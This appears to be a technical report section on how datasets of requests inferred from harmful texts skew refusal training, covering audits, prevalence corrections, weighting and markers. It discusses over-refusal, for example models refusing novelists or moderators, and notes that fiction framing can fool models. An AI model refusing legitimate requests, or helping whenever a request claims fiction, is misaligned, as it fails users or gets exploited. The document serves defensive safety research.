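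Some harmful texts come from harmless requests. In *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (Hu, Wei and Atluri, 2026), people separately rated 1,250 prompts and the answers that GPT-4 or GPT-5.1 gave with content filters turned off. Of the 141 harmful answers, 32 followed prompts that the raters considered safe. In these cases, the model typically added harmful detail that nobody had asked for. Anyone who inferred a harmful request for all 141 answers would be wrong about 23 per cent of them.

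The error depends on how harmful the text is. Of those 32 answers, 29 had the lowest level of harm and three had the middle level. All seven of the most harmful answers followed harmful prompts. The error also varies by subject. Of the answers with violent content, 42 per cent followed prompts without any, compared with 19 per cent for sexual content. Assuming a harmful request is therefore much safer for the most harmful texts than for borderline ones.

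Annotators wrote these prompts to cover different levels of harm, so the 23 per cent does not describe real traffic. About 850 of the prompts were harmful, and 13 per cent of them got a harmful answer, compared with 8 per cent of the 400 or so safe ones. The safe prompts were written for a study of harmful subjects, so ordinary requests would surely get harmful answers much less often. But harmless requests could still produce most of the harmful texts if there were enough of them. If they outnumbered harmful requests by 100 to one, and 13 per cent of harmful requests still got a harmful answer, this would happen if more than 0.13 per cent of harmless requests got one.

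The selection of texts can make this worse. Hu and colleagues had GPT-5 grade the answers for each type of harm, and people agreed with only 23 per cent of its harmful ratings. Nearly half of the grading errors they examined involved educational or explanatory text. If a builder uses such a grader to select harmful texts, a reverse model may have to invent a bad purpose for a harmless explanation. People also disagree, even when they can see the real prompt. Rao and colleagues report agreement of 0.55 between annotators on whether a prompt was harmful, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

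Researchers have measured several causes of this skew, but not its size in a set of inferred requests. The skew could make a model miss harmful requests if it learns to refuse only when the user admits a bad purpose. It could also cause over-refusal, because a model that has only seen requests for threatening letters refused may also refuse a novelist who asks for one.

### Details copied from the text

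A text contains details that its request did not, and a reverse model cannot easily identify which ones the user supplied. Some methods favor including them all. *HSS-Synth*, for example, has a rule about keeping names and key data. Inferred requests should therefore be more specific than real ones and share more words with the text.

In machine translation, Caswell and colleagues measured the share of words in a German sentence that also appeared in its English source. The overlap was 5.9 per cent in real pairs and 11.4 per cent in pairs whose English had been back-translated from the German. Their system learned to copy more when the source was marked as synthetic. When they put that marker in front of real English sentences, the overlap between the system's translations and the English rose from 8.9 to 10.7 per cent.

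*Suri* (2024) shows why careful checking does not remove the skew. Its developers inferred an instruction with a list of constraints for each long text, and more than half of the constraints concerned content. Three annotators checked 30 of the pairs and found that the texts fully met about 87 per cent of the constraints and partly met the rest. The instructions were therefore faithful to the texts, but even an entirely faithful instruction can list details that no user would have known or bothered to type.

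Evidence on whether inferred requests are longer than real ones is mixed. In *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026), synthetic questions averaged 15.7 words, while the questions students actually asked a question-answering system averaged 6.8. Nguyen and colleagues, however, found that real chatbot requests from ShareGPT were substantially longer than the ones they inferred. People who use a chatbot may write at length or paste in whole documents, while students looking for a timetable type a few words. Length alone is therefore a poor sign that a request contains details copied from the answer, since a real request may be long because it includes material that never appears in the answer.

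For harmful requests, the best evidence of copying is the length of the requests in Safer-Instruct, which suggests that they repeat details from the harmful texts but does not prove it. If copying is common, a model trained on such requests may fail to refuse short questions on the same subject. It may also associate refusal with harmless details. If many threatening letters in the collection mention dogs or parking spaces, the requests will mention them too, and the model could start refusing questions about ordinary disputes between neighbours.

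### Common requests in place of rare ones

A reverse model that always gives its best guess favours common kinds of request, so a collection of its guesses should have fewer rare kinds and more repeated phrases than a collection of real requests.

Nguyen and colleagues made the closest comparison with logged requests. In equal numbers of instructions, they found fewer different three-word sequences in their inferred instructions than in those from ShareGPT. They also used a model to tag each instruction with its subjects and intentions. The inferred instructions had 5.6 tags on average and the ShareGPT ones 6.2, while two sets of instructions that models had written without a source text had 3.6 and 3.1. Inferring requests from real texts seems to recover much, but not all, of the variety of real requests.

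Length did not fully explain the difference. When the researchers removed the longest ShareGPT requests so that both sets averaged about 69 tokens, the ShareGPT requests still produced a better model. However, ShareGPT users chose to share their conversations, so their requests may be more interesting than what most people type.

The students' questions complicate the prediction, because there the synthetic set was more evenly spread than the real one. Class schedules accounted for 27.0 per cent of the real questions but only 8.3 per cent of the synthetic ones. The three most heavily used information sources in each set covered 44.4 per cent of the real questions and 15.1 per cent of the synthetic ones. Academic calendars were the subject of 7.5 per cent of the real questions and none of the synthetic ones.

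Two influences could explain both results. For a single text, the reverse model tends to produce common wording and purposes. Across the dataset, the choice of texts determines how often each subject appears. If a builder collects 5,000 posts from each of four forums, each on a different subject, the four subjects will be equally common in the dataset, regardless of how often people ask about them. Sampling from the reverse model could correct the wording but would not add subjects missing from the collection.

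Researchers have measured this skew for harmless requests, and its direction depends on how the builder collects the texts. With harmful requests, a model trained on them would most likely miss kinds of harm that are rare or absent in the data. Repetition could also make the model refuse harmless requests, as with the requests for blog posts.

### Harmful requests that left no text

A reverse model can infer a request only from a text that exists. A chatbot that refuses a request produces no harmful text, so the available texts come disproportionately from requests that chatbots fail to refuse. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks how to get into a neighbour's Wi-Fi. One model refuses and another starts listing steps. The request is equally harmful in both cases, but only the second exchange would leave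 a harmful text.

An invented example shows how this combines with the tendency to state purposes too openly. Suppose people make 1,000 open requests, which state a harmful aim, and 1,000 indirect requests for the same result, which don't state the aim. A chatbot refuses 95 per cent of the open requests and 50 per cent of the indirect ones, and writes texts in response to the rest. A reverse model then writes open requests for 80 per cent of those texts.

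| | Open | Indirect |
|---|---|---|
| Requests people make | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Requests the chatbot refuses | 950 | 500 |
| Harmful texts | 50 | 500 |
| Inferred requests | 440 | 110 |

Only 9 per cent of the texts came from open requests, but the reverse model inferred open requests for 80 per cent of them, so at least 390 of the 550 texts are paired with the wrong kind of request. The texts showed that the chatbot handled indirect requests poorly, but the reverse model turned most of them into examples of open requests, which the chatbot already refused.

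This affects how useful the dataset is. If training on it raises the refusal rate for open requests from 95 to 99 per cent and changes nothing else, the number of harmful answers falls from 550 to 510. If training on accurate requests instead raised the refusal rate for indirect requests from 50 to 80 per cent, the number would fall to 250.

The two skews can also cancel out, so that comparing totals does not reveal them. If the reverse model wrote open requests for exactly half of the texts, the dataset would have the same proportions as the requests people make, but at least 225 texts, or 41 per cent, would still have the wrong kind of request.

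Only some human-written texts reach a dataset, even though no chatbot could refuse to write them. Moderators delete some posts, web crawls do not reach private messages, and the dataset builder's filters remove more. In Safer-Instruct, the filters removed a far larger share of the self-harm texts than of the hate speech. Filters can also change the style of the requests. Nguyen and colleagues' instructions averaged 4.8 tags without filtering and between 5.1 and 5.6 with it, so their filter seems to have favoured more complex requests. The filter in the original work on instruction back-translation favoured shorter ones. A builder can determine the direction of the change only by comparing the requests before and after filtering.

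Even logs of real conversations have this problem once someone selects the harmful ones. Rao and colleagues used OpenAI's moderation tool to pick 944 harmful and 944 harmless prompts from the two chat logs, which together made up about 2 per cent of their training data. In one of their tests on harmful answers, the tool had an F1 score of 46.6, compared with 91.3 for GPT-4. If it was similarly weak on prompts, it would have missed many harmful requests that looked harmless, which are also the ones most likely to be missing from inferred data.

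Researchers have measured what filters do to harmless instructions, but the effect of refusals on which harmful texts exist is only a prediction. It depends on refusal rates, which vary between chatbots, and on how often people make each kind of request. The model is expected mainly to miss harm. It could also over-refuse if the builder responds by adding even more open requests, since these give it more refusals to imitate without teaching it about indirect requests.

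### Lost conversations, documents and instructions

A person may reach a harmful text in several steps. They might paste in a message from a bank, ask a chatbot to shorten it, and then type "Add that my account closes tonight unless I click the link". From the result, a reverse model would probably infer the request "Write a phishing message from a bank", although the user's last request looks like routine editing.

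Common datasets cannot reveal this difference because they leave out the context too. Nguyen and colleagues trained their reverse model on the first turn of each conversation, and kept only the first request and answer from each ShareGPT conversation for comparison. Hu and colleagues also used single requests, without hidden instructions, and point out that risk may build up over several turns. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) does look at whole conversations, and compares real and simulated users partly by how explicit their requests are and how they divide a goal between turns. A set of self-contained inferred requests would, by design, differ from real conversations in how goals are divided between turns.

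A model trained on self-contained requests would probably miss some harm, because it has no examples in which earlier turns make a harmless sentence harmful, but the size of this effect is still a prediction. A builder could cause the opposite problem by writing realistic follow-ups but leaving out the earlier turns. Training the model to refuse "Make it shorter and more urgent", with nothing else in the prompt, would teach it to refuse ordinary editing.

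Leaving out hidden instructions can also cause over-refusal. Suppose a company that trains content moderators has instructed a chatbot to write sample abuse, and an employee types "Ten more like those, please". If the samples end up in a collection of abusive texts, a reverse model might infer the request "Write ten abusive messages", which the dataset's builder would pair with a refusal. The dataset would contain no sign that the original request was legitimate, and a model trained on it might refuse a moderator who makes a similar request.

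## Measuring and reducing the skews

A builder can measure most of these skews by running the pipeline on texts whose real requests are on record and comparing each inferred request with the real one. Chat logs contain such texts, though harmful ones are a small part of any log.

### Running the audit

1. Take logged conversations in which a chatbot wrote a harmful text, and leave out any that the reverse model saw in training.
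2. Hide the request and everything before it, so that only the text remains.
3. Run the whole pipeline on the text, with the instructions, sampling settings and filters that will produce the dataset. Record which texts the filters discard.
4. Compare the real and inferred requests on purpose, length, wording shared with the text, and context.
5. Train a classifier to tell the real requests from the inferred ones.
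6. Report every result separately for each category of harm.

Annotators can measure the skew in purpose by labeling each request as stating a harmful purpose, a harmless one or none, without knowing which requests are real. The builder can measure shared wording by calculating what fraction of a request's words also appear in the text. To measure the skew in context, someone has to count how many real requests depend on an earlier turn, a pasted document or hidden instructions. The pipeline has no access to any of these, so nearly all its requests will be self-contained.

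Inferred requests can differ from human-written ones in how much their lengths vary, as well as in average length. In Li and colleagues' data, the unfiltered inferred instructions were on average more than twice as long as the human-written ones, but their lengths varied much less, with a standard deviation of 134 characters compared with 322. Trimming the inferred requests to the right average would probably still leave too few very short and very long ones.

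*Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (Jeong, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar audit of ordinary conversations. The researchers hid the last user message in 1,000 WildChat conversations and had GPT-5 reconstruct it from the earlier dialogue. A judge model then scored both versions from 1 to 5 on brevity, informality and how little information they gave at once. Higher scores meant a message was more typical of users. In the 998 usable pairs, the real messages averaged 4.07 and the reconstructions 2.94. The gap was widest for information, at 1.56 points, because GPT-5 tended to put the details and conditions into a single message. GPT-5 did not see the chatbot's reply to the hidden message, so the experiment does not measure the effect of copying from that reply. Such copying would probably widen this gap.

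Human reviewers may not notice such differences. In *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026), people ranked a real prompt, a model-written prompt and one made from a template, shown side by side, by how likely a person was to have written them. They put the real prompt first 39.2 per cent of the time and the model-written one 36.1 per cent.

A classifier is more sensitive, but its accuracy must be compared with a baseline. In *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, Suh and Chang (2026) trained simple classifiers to identify which of several collections of real conversations a user's messages came from. Guessing between two collections would be right 50 per cent of the time. The classifiers were right 62.8 per cent of the time for two releases of WildChat and 86.8 per cent for two collections of conversations that users had shared. For three other pairs, they selected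 subsets with the same mix of tasks, topics, follow-ups and lengths, and accuracy was still between 74.9 and 83.2 per cent.

If a builder compares inferred requests with requests from an unrelated log, an accuracy of 80 per cent may only reflect their different sources. The audit avoids this because both requests in each pair belong to the same text. Accuracy well above 50 per cent on pairs kept out of training is then good evidence of a skew, although it doesn't show which one. The builder should first delete any placeholders that the log's publisher put in for names and other private details, since a classifier could use them to identify the real requests. A few hundred pairs may be enough. Suh and Chang's classifier was right 65.3 per cent of the time after training on 400 conversations from each of three collections, and 72.5 per cent of the time after training on 40,000 from each.

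### Correcting the share of harmful purposes

A builder can also use the audit's error rates to estimate how many of the requests behind other texts stated a harmful purpose. The method comes from medicine. *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978) shows that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of the share who have the disease, and gives the adjustment now called the Rogan–Gladen formula.

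With the pipeline as the test, sensitivity is the share of requests with a stated harmful purpose for which the pipeline also infers one, and specificity is the share of all other requests for which it infers none. In an invented example, a builder measures both rates on 500 logged pairs. The pipeline infers a harmful purpose for 90 of the 100 requests with a stated one, so its sensitivity is 0.90. It infers none for 240 of the other 400, so its specificity is 0.60.

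The builder then runs the pipeline on 400 new pairs. Twelve per cent of the real requests state a harmful purpose, compared with 46 per cent of the inferred ones.

| | Inferred request states a harmful purpose | Inferred request does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real request states a harmful purpose | 43 | 5 | 48 |
| Real request does not | 141 | 211 | 352 |
| Total | 184 | 216 | 400 |

The formula recovers the true share from the observed one:

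true share = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

= (0.46 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.06 / 0.50 = 0.12

The correction reverses the way the errors arise. The pipeline correctly infers a harmful purpose for 90 per cent of the 12 per cent of requests that have one, which is 10.8 per cent of all requests. It wrongly infers one for 40 per cent of the other 88 per cent, which is 35.2 per cent of all requests. In total, it infers a harmful purpose for 46 per cent of requests.

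The two rates must come from other pairs. If the builder calculated them from the same 400 pairs, the formula would return 12 per cent however bad the pipeline was, because it would only reverse the builder's calculation.

If the rates are exact, the standard error is

√(0.46 × 0.54 / 400) / 0.50 ≈ 0.05

or about 5 percentage points. The builder only estimated the rates, however. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula that includes this further uncertainty, and it raises the standard error to 6.6 points. A 95 per cent interval would then run from zero to about 25 per cent. Almost all of the increase comes from the specificity, so further pairs with harmless requests would help more than further pairs with harmful ones. Running the pipeline on more texts has a limited effect. Even with unlimited texts, the error would be 4.4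 points unless the builder also collected more pairs with known requests.

Counting the purposes directly in the 400 real requests gives a standard error of only 1.6 points, so the correction is useful only for texts whose requests are unknown. The 400 pairs are for testing whether the correction works.

### When the correction fails

The correction fails when the texts contain no information about purpose, because the denominator of the formula is then zero. The denominator is the difference between the rates at which the pipeline infers a harmful purpose for requests that stated one and for requests that did not. In the example, these rates are 90 and 40 per cent, a difference of 0.50. Without information about purpose, the two rates must be equal. If both are 46 per cent, for instance, the sensitivity is 0.46 and the specificity 0.54, and the formula becomes zero divided by zero. The observed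 share would be 46 per cent whatever the true share was.

The estimate becomes nearly useless well before the denominator reaches zero. With a sensitivity of 0.48 and a specificity of 0.54, the denominator is 0.02 and the standard error for 400 texts is about 125 percentage points. One extra harmful guess would move the estimate by 12.5 points. The letter to the former partner would be close to this case, because all four possible requests would produce much the same letter.

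*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) calls this denominator J and recommends reporting it, with an interval, before trusting any corrected figure. The paper covers judge models that grade answers, but the formula is the same. Fiedler also warns against reusing error rates, because a smaller J magnifies the effect of any mistake in them. On biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.38 for one model's answers but only 0.09 for another's, with an interval that included zero. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, reused rates made the more accurate model look clearly worse.

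The same danger arises when a builder measures error rates on chatbots' outputs and applies them to texts from the web. Lee and colleagues show that the formula still works when the true share differs between two collections, provided the sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Angry people may write more openly than chatbots, which could lead the pipeline to infer harmful purposes more often. If this lowered the specificity from 0.60 to 0.50, a true share of 12 per cent would give an observed share of 54.8 per cent, and the formula with the old rates would return 29.6 per cent. Many web texts also had no request, so they fit in neither row of the table. Forum threads in which one person asks for a text and another writes it would allow a partial check, because they show the request.

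Error rates can also differ between categories of harm. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction to GPT-5.4's judgements of 65,704 pairs of review comments, and lists the assumption of constant error rates as a limitation. The method reports zero where the formula gives a negative share, which in the invented example would happen in any category with an observed share below 40 per cent. A negative result may only mean that the specificity is higher in that category. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a real failure of this kind. An automatic check on a batch of conversations reported no defects, so the corrected estimate was zero or less, but human reviewers had confirmed 23 defects.

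### Several requests for one text

Instead of choosing one request for each text, a builder can keep several and give them weights that add up to one. Each request has its own right answer, and the training loss for the text is

loss = Σ weight × loss(right answer | request)

For the letter to the former partner, the request for a real threat would have a weight of 0.13 and be answered with a refusal, while the novelist's request would have a weight of 0.48 and get a helpful answer. Across many such letters, requests for real threats would keep their 13 per cent share, whereas a fixed rule for choosing one request would make that share either 0 or 100 per cent.

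The audit can test the weights by checking whether, among requests with a weight of about 0.8, roughly 80 per cent have the same purpose as the real request. But where the text reveals nothing about purpose, the weights only restate the prior. Weights that match the true proportions may also be unsuitable for training, since a rare but serious kind of request might have too little weight for the model to learn to refuse it. Safer-Instruct and RefuseWeb used a single request per text, so their results do not show whether weighting would help.

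Contrasting requests, which pair one text with both a harmful and a harmless request, do not depend on a posterior. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* uses a related method to counter over-refusal. A model lists the harmless elements of a harmful request, then rewrites the request with only the changes needed to remove the harm. GPT-4o must be willing to answer the rewritten request. For the letter, the result might be "Write a letter to my former partner". Training on this request teaches a model that those words are not dangerous in themselves. The novelist's request teaches something different because it keeps the threat and changes the purpose.

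Anyone can type "for my novel", so a model that learned to help whenever a request mentioned fiction would be easy to fool. Contrasting requests therefore suit texts like the letter, which does little harm unless someone sends it, and which a stalker could write without help. If the text is working instructions for making a weapon, the model should refuse both requests, and the dataset should include some pairs like this. The wording also has to vary independently of the purpose. If the harmful requests always said "my ex" and the harmless ones "a former partner", the model could learn to respond to the phrase instead of the purpose. The original letter may name real people, so a newly written one would be a safer answer for the novelist.

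### Allowing the answer "no request"

A pipeline that can decline to infer a request should infer fewer false requests for texts that nobody asked for, such as posts by people in distress. To test how well it declines, the builder needs both the logged pairs and texts known to have had no request. Posts written before chatbots existed are a convenient source of the latter, although a model might recognise them by their age.

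Even a fairly good pipeline writes requests for many texts that never had one. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 web texts had no request, and that the pipeline declines to write one for 70 per cent of these and, mistakenly, for 10 per cent of the others. It would still write requests for 240 texts that had none and for 180 that had one, so 57 per cent of the requests in the dataset would be invented. Declining can also create a new skew if it removes far more texts from one category of harm than from another, so the builder should report the percentage of texts declined in each category.

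Whether declining to guess a request is worth the loss of data depends on the dataset's purpose, since even an invented request can be good enough for teaching refusal. Declining matters most when the dataset claims to show what people ask for, or when a wrong guess would do damage, such as turning a suicidal person's post into a request paired with a flat refusal.

### Marking synthetic examples

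Tagged back-translation puts a marker in front of machine-made source sentences, and the same could be done with inferred requests. Caswell and colleagues also shuffled and deleted words in all the real English sentences of a training set. The system's score on ordinary English fell by only 2.5 BLEU points, so the damage did little harm but added nothing useful. In English-to-Romanian translation, a system trained with plain back-translation scored 32.6, compared with 32.0 when the back-translated sentences were damaged and 33.0 when they were marked.

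More specific markers may work better. *No Language Left Behind* (2022), a project to translate between many languages, used a separate marker for each of three sources of extra data, which worked better than a single marker for all three. A dataset builder could likewise use one marker for requests inferred from forum posts and another for those inferred from stories.

Li and colleagues used sentences as markers for inferred instructions. They added "Answer in the style of an AI Assistant." to the human-written pairs and "Answer with knowledge from web search." to the inferred ones. A model trained with these sentences won 66.5 per cent of comparisons with an older model when it was given both sentences while answering. A model trained without them won 60.0 per cent. Each figure has a standard error of about 3 points, so the difference may be partly due to chance. The first model won 62.7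 per cent when it answered without the sentences.

Their experiment was about general helpfulness, but they also tried 30 sensitive prompts and found that the sentence from the human-written pairs tended to produce safer answers. This points to a risk for refusal data, which is that the marker can change how safely a model behaves. If every refusal followed a marked request and every helpful answer followed an unmarked one, the model could learn to refuse only when it saw the marker, which real users never type. A builder who uses markers therefore needs marked requests with helpful answers and unmarked requests with refusals. (The tag that Maini and colleagues used for SafeLM marks harmful content, not synthetic origin, so its success is no evidence for this remedy.)

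The order of training can replace the marker. *Tag-less Back-Translation* (2019) trains a system on synthetic pairs first and then on real pairs, and reports better translations than with markers for English–Vietnamese and English–German. For refusal data, this would mean finishing the training with requests that people actually wrote.

### Mixing and reweighting

Even a few real requests help. Li and colleagues found that their filtered inferred pairs, used alone, were no better than human-written pairs, but that the two together were much better than the human-written pairs alone. In refusal data, real and inferred requests must also be mixed so that a request's origin doesn't predict whether it is refused. If a dataset has 2,000 refusals, 1,500 of them for inferred requests, and 8,000 helpful answers, then 75 per cent of the helpful answers, or 6,000, should also be for inferred requests.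 The other 500 refusals need real harmful requests, which are hard to find. Those from red-teamers may not resemble what other people type, and the builder cannot train on the pairs set aside for the audit.

Reweighting makes some inferred requests count more than others in training. The audit's classifier can supply the weights. If it gives a request a probability s of being real, the weight is

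weight = s / (1 − s)

A request with s = 0.5 has a weight of 1, and one with s = 0.2 has a weight of 0.25. Suh and Chang used this formula to select training data for models that simulate users. Each simulator was trained on conversations from six collections and then had to imitate the users in a seventh. For Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, selection lowered the simulator's perplexity from 5.36 to 5.14, while doubling the amount of randomly chosen data lowered it only to 5.26. The simulators wrote users' messages, so the experiment does not show how reweighting affects refusals.

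Reweighting cannot supply missing kinds of request, and if a kind is very rare, a handful of examples will have enormous weights. It also corrects the share of each kind of request without fixing texts that are paired with the wrong request. In the audit example, weights of 0.26 for the inferred requests with a harmful purpose and 1.63 for the rest would restore the true share of harmful requests, 12 per cent. But only 43 of the 184 texts with a harmful inferred purpose came from a request that had one, and the weights would not change that. The wrong pairs matter little if the text is not used in training, but a dataset that presents the pairs as evidence about users would still be wrong.

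A builder can also change how the reverse model writes. Jeong and colleagues found a direction in a model's activations that separates the user's point of view from the assistant's. Pushing the model in this direction made its requests shorter and more casual. At one layer, tripling the strength of the push raised the judge's score from 1.92 to 3.39. It also raised the share of each request's wording that matched the task description from about 30 to 63 per cent, so making the style more natural this way might make copying worse.

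### Uses that need no inferred request

In preference training such as DPO, a harmful text can serve as the rejected answer to a real request on the same subject, which the builder can take from a log. This is worth trying because most of the advantage in the Safer-Instruct results appeared only after DPO. However, the text may not answer the borrowed request, and the model might then learn to avoid answers that are off-topic or sound like a forum post. A round-trip check could remove the worst matches.

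An output classifier judges only the text a model produces, so it can be trained on harmful texts without recovering the requests behind them. For example, one of the two classifiers behind SafeLM is a small embedding model that Maini and colleagues fine-tuned on about 10,000 web texts, using safety scores from a larger model. But a classifier that sees only the letter must treat the stalker and the novelist alike, so it is a poor choice when the right response depends on purpose. It is better suited to texts that are dangerous whoever asks for them.

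Developers can also keep the texts in pretraining and add a warning. For SafeLM, Maini and colleagues inserted a tag at random points in harmful passages, at a rate of 5 per cent of the passage's length. After the mathematics round, SafeLM complied with 8 per cent of harmful requests, while a model trained with the tag only during instruction training complied with about 30 per cent. The second model had standard pretraining, without SafeLM's other safety data, which may explain some of the difference.

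### Acceptance checklist

A dataset of inferred requests is ready for refusal training if its builder can show that:

- the audit covered the whole pipeline, including the filters, and used logged pairs that the reverse model had not seen;
- every result appears separately for each category of harm, with the number of pairs behind it;
- each corrected share comes with its sensitivity, specificity and J, and the interval for J stays well above zero;
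- no safety label depends on a purpose that only the reverse model supplied;
- the pipeline can answer "no request", and the builder has measured how often it invents one;
- inferred requests make up about the same share of the refusals as of the helpful answers;
- the trained model refuses real harmful requests and answers real harmless ones that resemble them;
- the documentation calls the requests inferred and records the source of every text.
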